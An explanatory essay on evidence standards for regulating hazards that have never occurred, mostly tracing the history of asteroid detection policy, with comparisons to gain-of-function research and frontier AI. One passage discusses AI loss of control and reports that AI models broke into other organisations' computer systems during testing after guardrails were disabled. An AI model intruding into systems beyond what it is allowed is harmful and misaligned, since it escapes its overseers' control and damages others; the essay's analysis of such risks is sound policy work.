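# Evidence standards for regulating AI hazards that have never yet occurred

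## What counts as evidence about a hazard that has never occurred?

An unprecedented hazard is a harmful event that has not happened in recorded history, though parts of it may have occurred or something like it may have happened in the distant past. Governments have acted against such hazards before. The United States has paid astronomers since the 1990s to look for asteroids large enough to wreck civilisation, and in 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Lawmakers now face a comparable choice about the most capable AI systems. Each decision depends on an evidence standard, which is the amount and kind of evidence a decision-maker requires before taking a given measure.

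Most safety regulation starts with a count of past harms. Road engineers put up a barrier where cars have left the road, and drug regulators withdraw a medicine when reports of liver damage accumulate. They use the count to judge how bad the problem is, and a later count to judge whether the measure worked. Regulators have neither count for a hazard that has never occurred, and scientists can't reasonably cause the disaster to see whether it is possible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* when assessing the most dangerous AI behaviours. Responsible researchers may never be able to test these behaviours realistically, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

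Predictions can also rest on evidence other than past harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This is a favourable example because physicists understand the weapon and engineers built it to explode. Most unprecedented hazards are harder to predict, and how much harder depends on what has already happened.

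### Three situations

Large asteroids struck the Earth before human societies existed. About 66 million years ago, one some ten kilometres wide hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and most scientists attribute the extinction of the dinosaurs to it. Astronomers can estimate how often such collisions occur from craters on the Earth and the Moon. In 1908 a smaller event, an explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, flattened hundreds of square miles of forest. But the record includes no large impact on a world with cities, harvests and trade.

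No investigation has established that an enhanced virus escaped from a laboratory and started a pandemic, although the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. The parts of this hazard have happened separately, however. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, scientists have given viruses new properties, and laboratory workers have caught the viruses they were studying, as several did with SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Analysts therefore have some data on the separate parts but must argue about how they would combine.

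Serious loss of control over an AI system has no precedent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts cited in the report consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. A hazard that has never occurred can still gain a partial precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, in Anthropic's case during testing. People had disabled some of the guardrails, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). These intrusions fall far short of serious loss of control, but they resemble one component of it.

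### Mechanisms, near-misses and risk models

Without a count, decision-makers have three kinds of evidence to work with.

Mechanistic plausibility is evidence that each step leading to the harm is possible, given known science. For example, an electric heater pushed up against a curtain is a hazard even in a room that has never had a fire, because the heater gives off heat and heat can ignite cloth. Some AI developers use the same test to decide which dangers to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one company's policy, under which the company tracks a risk only if it can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and simulate scenarios along it.

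We can establish from a mechanism that something can happen, but we learn little about how often. Most heaters next to curtains, for example, never start a fire. When Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", they are grading the strength of the evidence, and they warn readers not to take the phrase as "unlikely". Detail can also mislead, because each step added to a story makes it more vivid but cannot make it more probable. And reasoning from known science fails when the science is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's rate of cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

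A near-miss is an event that could have led to the harm but did not, or did so only on a small scale. For example, a driver nods off on the motorway and wakes when the tyres hit the rumble strip. The driver learns that the first safeguard failed on this road after this many hours, which no theory of fatigue could have shown. Near-misses are also far more common than disasters, so they are useful to industries that have few disasters to study. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (2022) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of reported failures at reactors and how investigators trace each one to its cause.

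But the same driver may conclude that he always wakes up in time. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager was rated about the same as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose the riskier option. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Two honest observers can therefore cite the same near-miss on opposite sides of an argument. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the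 physicist Richard Feynman warned, in a passage that *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes, that having escaped a danger before guarantees nothing about the next time unless people completely understand the danger.

A risk model combines the chances of separate steps into an estimate for the whole event. Suppose a traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both will fail one morning in ten thousand. But if both clocks run off the same socket, one power cut stops both, so the chance of both failing may be close to the chance of a power cut. The estimate of one in ten thousand could then be far too low, even though the multiplication was correct.

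Models are still useful because they give a number that people can compare with other risks, and because anyone who disagrees has to say which step they dispute. But their inputs often have to come from experts' qualitative judgements instead of data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decision-makers cannot avoid using such judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. For AI, even expert judgement is difficult. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk of losing control is.

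There is a deeper problem with models that produce very small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only the first factor, P(X | A), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility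 that the argument is flawed.

Even careful scientific work sometimes contains flaws. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

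Doubt about an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because the true chance could be much higher but only very slightly lower. The paper acknowledges, however, that nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Its formula is therefore a reason to distrust a tiny number and ask for a second, independent argument, but it doesn't provide a better number.

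### Being wrong in two directions

A regulator can err by acting on a false alarm (a false positive) or by failing to act on a real danger (a false negative). With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other, a trade-off that Carl Cranor stresses in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993). Scientists usually guard against false positives, because later research builds on what they accept as true. A regulator who does the same will let more real dangers through.

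The American swine flu campaign of 1976, described in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, was a response to an epidemic that never came. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. All three kinds of evidence suggested a serious threat. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, the outbreak looked like a near-miss, and rough theories of influenza cycles suggested that a major epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal, but the committee never properly discussed this option in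 its meeting. Stockpiling the vaccine would have required much weaker evidence than injecting 200 million people with it.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and accepted only four, including swine flu. About a third turned out to involve real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The count is low partly because they required high confidence, after the fact, that the danger had not existed. Such confidence will seldom be possible for a hazard that has never occurred. If a government bans an experiment and no pandemic follows, that outcome is equally consistent with the ban having worked and with it having been unnecessary.

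Expected loss is one way to weigh the two errors against each other. It is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected loss of a thousand deaths. By this standard, a measure that costs C and would fully prevent a loss of size L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C divided by L, so a larger possible loss justifies acting at a lower probability.

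Taken far enough, comparing expected losses seems to forbid everything, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh the benefits of any action. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause that outcome, and the two expected losses cancel out. A plausible mechanism therefore helps identify which hazards deserve a calculation, even though it doesn't give their probability. This leaves open how strong the mechanism must be, a question on which versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before proof, also differ.

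When the evidence is thin, a decision about regulation depends heavily on the burden of proof, which determines whether the evidence must come from those who want to regulate an activity or those who want to go ahead with it. *Affirmative safety* gives the example of infant cribs, whose makers often have to show that their product is safe before they sell it. In many other areas, a product stays on sale until somebody shows that it does harm. When a hazard has never occurred, both sides may be unable to prove their case, and the decision then goes against the side with the burden of proof.

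The remaining term is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing technologies already pose. Bommasani and colleagues recommend centring AI policy on it, and they use search engines as one point of comparison. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same help as a model, the model has added little risk. The answer can change with the baseline, because a model may add only slightly to the danger of last year's model but a good deal to the danger of a world without either.

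### Asteroids, pathogens and frontier AI

In the 1990s the US Congress asked NASA to look for objects that might strike the Earth, and NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Telescopes cost little compared with the loss they might help prevent, and searching harms nobody. Searching also improves the evidence, because astronomers no longer have to guess about an asteroid once they have worked out its orbit.

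The pathogen case is about whether to stop some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The disputes concern experiments that could produce a potential pandemic pathogen, which is one likely to spread well between people, cause severe disease and meet little immunity. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of people in influenza research. Influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012, and in October 2014 the US government halted new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Unlike the asteroid search, these pauses had opponents with something to lose, who argued that the experiments helped the world prepare for natural pandemics.

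Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of its harms are already on record. Bengio and colleagues list scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, and report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Regulators can, in principle, count these harms. Two hazards that dominate the policy debate have not occurred: serious loss of control and a mass-casualty biological attack enabled by an AI model. The public evidence on the biological hazard is largely test results and attempts that companies say they stopped. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked people who tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

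## What evidence persuaded governments to search for dangerous asteroids?

Scientists warned about asteroid impacts for decades before anyone in government paid attention. In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's, and in 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of one a few miles wide hitting the planet. According to Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), several eminent researchers later suggested that impacts might have caused mass extinctions, but their colleagues ignored the idea. Clark Chapman is a planetary scientist who took part in many of the events he describes and argued for an asteroid search.

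The idea that asteroids could be dangerous gained ground in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the extinction that ended the dinosaurs. They proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused it. At Gubbio in Italy, they had found a thin layer from the time of the extinction that was rich in iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Many palaeontologists resisted this explanation. In 1991, geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico, roughly 200 kilometres across, as the impact site. Estimates of the asteroid's size based on the crater were consistent with those based on the debris.

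The Alvarez paper made it plausible that an asteroid impact could cause harm worldwide. Morrison (2005) points out in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had about a billionth of the Earth's mass, yet it redirected the course of evolution. A much smaller one might therefore ruin harvests around the world without causing an extinction. But impacts as large as the dinosaur-killing one happen about once every 100 million years, too rarely to concern legislators. To make a case for action, scientists had to work out how often smaller objects hit the Earth and how much harm they would do.

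### How often impacts happen

Erosion has removed most of the Earth's craters, but the Moon's remain. Apollo astronauts brought back lunar rocks, and laboratories dated them. Once scientists knew the age of a lunar plain, they could count its craters and calculate how often objects of each size had struck it, averaged over about three billion years. The Earth travels through the same part of space, so they could convert the Moon's impact rates into rates for the Earth, even for sizes of impact that nobody has ever witnessed.

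In a second method, astronomers estimate how many asteroids cross the Earth's orbit and calculate how long such orbits last. By the end of 1992 they had catalogued only 163 Earth-crossing asteroids, including nearly all those wider than five kilometres but less than a tenth of those around one kilometre. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) nevertheless found in *The Impact Hazard* that the two methods agreed well for objects over 100 metres wide, which account for most of the risk. The agreement was reassuring because the methods could go wrong in different ways. A recent change in the impact rate would barely affect a count of craters formed over three billion years, but it would show in a count of today's asteroids.

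The Tunguska explosion of 1908 helped with the other half of the problem, the damage. Instruments in Europe had recorded its pressure wave, from which scientists estimated an energy of 10 to 20 megatons of TNT, and they knew roughly how much forest it had flattened. Morrison and colleagues scaled up from there with a formula:

A = 10,000 × Y^(2/3)

Here A is the area destroyed in hectares and Y is the energy in megatons. An explosion with a thousand times the energy therefore destroys a hundred times the area. They assumed that buildings would fall wherever trees had fallen, and that people were spread evenly over the land. On those assumptions, a repeat of Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average. In reality, most such explosions would happen over empty country and kill hardly anyone.

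Tunguska was no guide to what a much larger impact would do to the climate. For that, scientists had to rely on models.

### The size that would threaten civilisation

In 1990 a committee of the US House of Representatives directed NASA to study how to find more of these asteroids. The committee accepted that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but thought the consequences made it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". A working group led by David Morrison, a NASA scientist, proposed a search in its 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*.

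NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* concluded that the greatest risk came from objects just large enough to disturb the climate of the whole planet, which it put at between one and two kilometres across. The impact of such an object would throw fine dust into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight. A temperature drop of a few degrees lasting many months would ruin crops, and few countries store a year's supply of food.

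To estimate how large an object this would take, Morrison and colleagues relied on calculations by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and others. Dust from a 100,000-megaton impact would have effects like those of the largest volcanic eruptions, with crops failing across at least one region. At a million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight would get through. Toon's group called the range between these two energies a grey area. Morrison and colleagues chose 500,000 megatons as the most likely threshold, which corresponds to an asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometres wide. On the lunar crater curve, an impact of that size happens once every 500,000 years.

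They admitted that the true threshold could be ten times higher or lower. That range covers asteroids from just under one kilometre to just under four kilometres wide, and average intervals between such impacts from 100,000 years to several million. The death toll was even less certain. Chapman and Morrison had defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and they then assumed 1.5 billion deaths. That number did not come from a study of how famine would unfold, and the scientists said that they could not tell how resilient society would be. *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) found that researchers still concentrated on the physical effects a quarter of a century later. Their studies omitted some human consequences, such as an asteroid explosion inadvertently starting a nuclear war.

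The working group was uncertain how wide an asteroid had to be to cause a global catastrophe, so it cautiously proposed searching for all those wider than one kilometre, the smallest size that might cause one. If the true threshold was two or three kilometres, the search would have wasted a little telescope time on asteroids too small to cause a global catastrophe.

The plan was to build six telescopes around the world for about $50 million and run them for $10 million a year. Over roughly 25 years, they would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids wider than a kilometre, which would have taken more than a century at the 1992 rate of discovery. NASA estimated that the search could cut the risk from impacts by up to 75%.

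### One chance in 20,000

Chapman and Morrison published their own analysis in *Nature* in January 1994. It became the best-known statement of the case because it turned the hazard into a number that people could compare with other dangers. The companion chapter by Morrison and colleagues shows how the calculation works. They calculated the expected loss per year for each kind of impact, using its frequency as the probability:

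| Kind of impact | Average interval | Deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Tunguska | A few centuries | 14,000 | Tens |
| Just above the threshold for global catastrophe | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | A few thousand |
| Like the one that ended the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

Impacts in the middle row account for most of the average death toll. Smaller impacts are more frequent but kill far fewer people, while larger ones are so rare that they would add little to the average even if they killed nearly everyone.

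If an impact that kills about a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years, a person's chance of dying in one this year is about 1 in 2 million. The lifetime risk is about 1 in 20,000, including a smaller contribution from tsunamis caused by asteroids that fall in the ocean. Because the threshold is uncertain, the true lifetime figure could be anywhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

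Chapman's (1998) testimony to Congress, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, reproduced the *Nature* paper's list of an American's chances of dying from various causes. The chance of dying from an impact was 1 in 20,000, the same as from a passenger aircraft crash. Death was more likely from car accidents (1 in 100), fires (1 in 800) and electrocution (1 in 5,000), and less likely from floods (1 in 30,000), tornadoes (1 in 60,000) and venomous bites or stings (1 in 100,000).

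The list gives the odds of dying in a car alongside the odds of dying from an asteroid impact, even though statisticians get the car odds from death certificates and the asteroid odds come from a risk model.

People also disagree about whether to average such deaths over time. In almost any human lifetime the number of deaths from impacts will be close to zero, so an average of a few thousand a year wrongly suggests a steady toll. Morrison himself wrote in 2005 that the yearly average was "meaningless to most people", and that society needs to know when and where the next impact will come. The average can also make the hazard look too small, because a billion and a half deaths in one year could end a civilisation that would easily survive the same number spread over 500,000 years. After a flood or an earthquake, other countries send help, but a global famine would leave no country able to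 do so.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, surveyed 200 students at the University of Oregon after they had read press articles about asteroid impacts. They ranked asteroid impact 14th out of 24 hazards, above floods and air travel. But when told to expect a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. That is a mistake, because these figures are averages and the next impact could come at any time. The sample was small and unrepresentative, although the researchers noted that some of their scientific colleagues made the same error.

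The averaging was more useful for deciding what to look for, because it showed that most of the risk came from the largest objects, which are also the easiest to see. The decision to search did not depend on the exact odds. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that policy needed no precise estimate of the frequency or consequences of impacts, because the real question is whether any particular asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, and astronomers can answer that with a telescope. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued that better information on the hazard was worth having because it was so cheap. If the odds had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, a search at $10 million a year would still have been easy to defend.

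### The impacts on Jupiter

NASA did very little with the 1992 proposal. The official in charge of its space science thought the search competed with basic research. NASA had reportedly set aside about $1.5 million for asteroid detection, but less than $500,000 reached the astronomers.

Chapman also describes a "giggle factor" that made talk of asteroid impacts hard to take seriously. The subject's reputation got worse in 1992, when weapons scientists met behind closed doors at Los Alamos to discuss how to stop an asteroid. Journalists suspected them of looking for a new use for missile defence after the Cold War, and some suspected the astronomers of wanting new telescopes. These suspicions didn't change the evidence from craters on the Moon, but they made it easier for officials to set the estimates aside.

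In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Astronomers had discovered the comet the year before, so they were watching through telescopes all over the world, and the public followed the pictures on the new World Wide Web. The impacts left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their back gardens.

The collision with Jupiter was weak evidence about the risk to the Earth. Objects strike Jupiter at least a thousand times more often than they strike the Earth, so a single collision there could hardly change a rate that scientists had worked out from lunar craters. It did give scientists some data on the effects of large explosions, and it let everyone else see the kind of event they had known only as a calculation.

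Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the last fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 had hit Jupiter. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* calls the collision a "focusing event" and argues that, without it, policy would have advanced far more slowly, if at all. Chapman's account suggests a weaker effect. The new committee, led by the geologist Gene Shoemaker, took nearly a year to report, and by then the excitement had faded. Its plan would have cost about $60 million over 15 years. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but advised against starting it because of budget pressure, and Congress held no hearings.

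Interest revived in 1998, with a false alarm about one asteroid in March, a congressional hearing in May and two Hollywood films that summer. NASA took on the search goal that year. The scientific estimate had barely changed. According to Chapman, the 1994 analysis was not fundamentally different from what a NASA workshop had concluded in 1981. The evidence had been good enough for at least a decade before the government acted, and the main change in that time was that more people were paying attention.

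Other governments did less than the United States. The Council of Europe's assembly passed a resolution supporting a search in 1996, and Japan announced funding for a telescope in 1998. A British government study confirmed NASA's conclusions. But Australia closed its search programme in 1996, and in 2005 Morrison was still asking why other countries had not joined the United States.

### How far the search has got

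The 1998 goal was to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre by the end of 2008. When Chapman testified that May, astronomers knew of about 245 out of an estimated 2,000, or 12%, and were on course to take nearly a century. Better electronic detectors and Air Force telescopes greatly sped up the search. By October 2002 the count had passed 600, on a budget of about $3.5 million a year, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003). NASA missed the deadline by about three years. Discover's *New Survey Softens Fears of Asteroid Impacts* describes how, in 2011, astronomers using WISE, an orbiting infrared telescope, reported that they had identified more than 90% of the asteroids at least half a mile wide. None was on course to hit the Earth in the near future.

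Part of this progress came from lower estimates of the total number of large asteroids, which fell from 2,000 to about 1,100 in 2003 and 934 in 2017. The estimated frequency of impacts fell too. In 1998 Chapman expected an object wider than a kilometre to hit the Earth about every 100,000 years, but by 2003 a NASA team had put the interval at half a million years. Morrison and colleagues had believed in 1993 that they knew the rate to within a factor of two, so they seem to have been overconfident about objects of this size.

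As the search neared its first goal, NASA asked a team of specialists whether it should look for smaller objects. The team's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2008 would cause an average of about 300 casualties a year. Tsunamis accounted for 53% of this, global climate effects for 30% and blasts on land for 17%. The tsunami "casualties" stood in for property damage, since most people on the coast would have time to leave. A search for 90% of the hazardous objects wider than 140 metres would cost between $236 million and $397 million, take 7 to 20 years, and bring the average below 30. The team concluded that the benefits would greatly exceed the costs.

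Congress adopted the 140-metre figure in a 2005 law that required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least that large by the end of 2020. The new goal met a more demanding evidence standard than the 1998 goal. A full cost-benefit analysis supported it, whereas the first search had followed from a rough argument that a global catastrophe was possible and telescopes were cheap.

Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, repeated that analysis with better models of the damage. They put the remaining risk at about 180 casualties a year and attributed 95% of it to the global effects of large impacts. Tsunamis, which had made up more than half of the risk in the 2003 analysis, now contributed almost nothing. The price of the search had risen to between $750 million and $2 billion. Stokes and colleagues still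 found it well worth the cost, but now largely because telescopes able to find 140-metre asteroids would also find most of the large ones that earlier searches had missed.

NASA had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 objects by the 2020 deadline, and it still has not met the goal as of 2026. Money has been the main obstacle. Stokes and colleagues judged that resources limited the search more than technology did, and that NASA would need a telescope in space to finish it. NASA is building that telescope, NEO Surveyor, but has not yet launched it.

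### Comets and the asteroids not yet found

A search for asteroids can reveal a coming impact but can't prevent it. If an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, people gain decades in which to evacuate the area or push it aside. If none is, the search shows that they were safe all along. These benefits cover only the asteroids that astronomers have found. For the few large ones still missing, the original estimate of the odds is the only evidence available.

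Long-period comets are a harder problem because they spend most of their time far from the Sun. Astronomers cannot list them in advance and might get a year's warning at most. Morrison and colleagues put their share of the total risk at roughly 25% in 1993, but Morrison told Congress 10% in 2002, and the NASA teams of 2003 and 2017 both put it at about 1%. Morrison explains that comets become scarcer relative to asteroids at smaller sizes and are virtually absent below one kilometre. They may still account for a significant part of the danger from the very largest objects.

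The philosopher Joel Marks thinks that planetary defence has neglected the worst case. In *The Worst Case* (2022), he cites an estimate that comets hit the Earth about a hundredth as often as asteroids but can carry more than a hundred times the energy, so the two may pose an equal risk. This doesn't follow if risk means expected deaths. The impact that ended the dinosaurs released at least a hundred times the energy of one at the threshold, but in the 1993 calculation a repeat would kill only about three times as many people, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. Marks's argument is stronger if human extinction is much worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time, which is a value judgement that astronomical evidence can't settle.

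Marks wants governments to have nuclear explosives ready to launch against a large comet. Chapman, who spent years arguing for the search, thought that preparing defences in advance was certainly not worth it. They agree that such a comet could appear at any time and that the chance in any one year is tiny. But keeping nuclear weapons ready is far more expensive and dangerous than running a telescope, so the evidence that justified the search may not justify the weapons.

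## How likely must an asteroid impact be before anyone acts?

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth on a particular date. They base this probability on measurements of that asteroid, whereas Chapman and Morrison based their figure of 1 in 20,000 on the average rate of impacts. With enough measurements, the probability becomes either zero or 100%. Governments have to decide how high it must be before they warn the public, plan a space mission or launch one.

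### From an uncertain orbit to a probability

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the background stars on as many nights as they can, then work out which orbit fits the measurements best. Every measurement is slightly off, so many other orbits fit almost as well. A computer can generate thousands of these orbits, favouring the ones that fit best, and follow each forward to the date of the close approach. If 13 in every 1,000 simulated asteroids hit the Earth, the impact probability is 1.3%.

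As observations accumulate, this probability often rises before it falls. Suppose the measurements show only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point on the line equally likely. The Earth sits on the line and covers about 12,700 kilometres of it, so the probability of an impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%. When the line shrinks to 100,000 kilometres, the probability either rises to 13% or, if the Earth is no longer on the line, drops to zero. Detlef Koschny, who chairs the international group that advises on asteroid missions, explained this to Scientific American by comparing the asteroid to a bullet on its way to a paper target. As the forecast of where the bullet will land improves, the bull's-eye fills more of the forecast area, until the forecast excludes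 it.

A rise in the impact probability is therefore normal, but it still matters. If the calculations are sound, one in every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will hit the Earth, as will three in every 100 that reach 3%.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised for communicating with the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that an asteroid reaches level 1 two or three times a year. Further observations usually return it to 0 quickly.

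Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which Steven Chesley and colleagues, including Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans, proposed in 2002. It compares the danger from one asteroid with the danger from all the others:

PS = log10 [PI / (fB × DT)], where fB = 0.03 × E^(-4/5)

PI is the probability of the impact, DT is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The background frequency, fB, is the chance per year of any impact with at least that much energy. For one megaton it is 0.03, or about once in 33 years.

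A value of 0 means that the impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy between now and that date. Each step of one is a factor of ten, so an asteroid at -2 poses a hundredth of the background risk. The scale measures something close to marginal risk because it compares a known asteroid with a danger that people already live with. The first calculations for the asteroid 2024 YR4 gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which put it above -2. That was high enough for the three centres that calculate impact probabilities, at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy, to check one another's work before publishing.

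### Two false alarms and a surprise

Astronomers had learned to make such checks after a false alarm in 1998. On 11 March, some of them announced a small chance that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would hit the Earth in 2028. Others took this to mean a chance of more than one in a thousand, and the story made headlines around the world. Astronomers issued a correction the next day.

Brian Marsden, whose office at the Minor Planet Center had made the announcement, pointed out that the publicity had led colleagues to find the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which ruled out a collision. His critics replied that his existing observations were enough to rule it out, so he only needed to ask someone to check the calculation. Chapman thought that the astronomers "should not have alerted the press until they knew what they were doing". He accepted that the direct harm was slight, since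 nobody had spent public money on a defence, but he worried that people would ignore a real warning later.

In December 2004 astronomers put the chance that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2029 at up to 2.7%, and it reached level 4 on the Torino scale. The calculation was sound. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the alert lasted only a few days because astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out the 2029 impact.

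On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with an energy of about half a megaton, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. Astronomers were expecting a different asteroid, 2012 DA14, to pass close to Earth that day. The one that exploded had approached from the direction of the Sun, and no survey had detected it. Nobody had calculated an impact probability for it, because astronomers can do that only for asteroids they have found.

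### The international thresholds

A United Nations working group had been discussing asteroid warnings for years before Chelyabinsk. Its work helped to produce two bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, collects observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which ESA chairs, brings together space agencies to recommend missions. On 1 February 2017, in Vienna, SMPAG accepted thresholds for three kinds of action:

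| Action | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Authorities start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the one per cent threshold as a compromise between raising too many alarms and warning too late, and as a number that the public and governments can understand. It attributes the low 20-metre limit to the damage at Chelyabinsk.

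It makes sense that planning a space mission requires a lower probability of impact than preparing towns and cities, because a spacecraft can take years to build and more years to arrive, whereas local officials can do little until astronomers know roughly where the asteroid would fall. Planning a mission is also cheap and doesn't commit anyone to flying it. The document sets no probability at which anyone should launch.

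### The test in 2025

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth, so it was already getting fainter. Estimates of its width ranged from 40 to 90 metres, and an asteroid at the upper end of that range could have devastated a city. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran simulations of how the probability of impact might change, and found a 70% chance that it would exceed 1%.

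On 29 January 2025, with the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.3%, IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise, and the UN passed it on to member states. The probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by NASA's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. ESA noted that this was a record for an asteroid wider than 30 metres. The next day, observations with a large telescope in Chile halved the figure. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004%.

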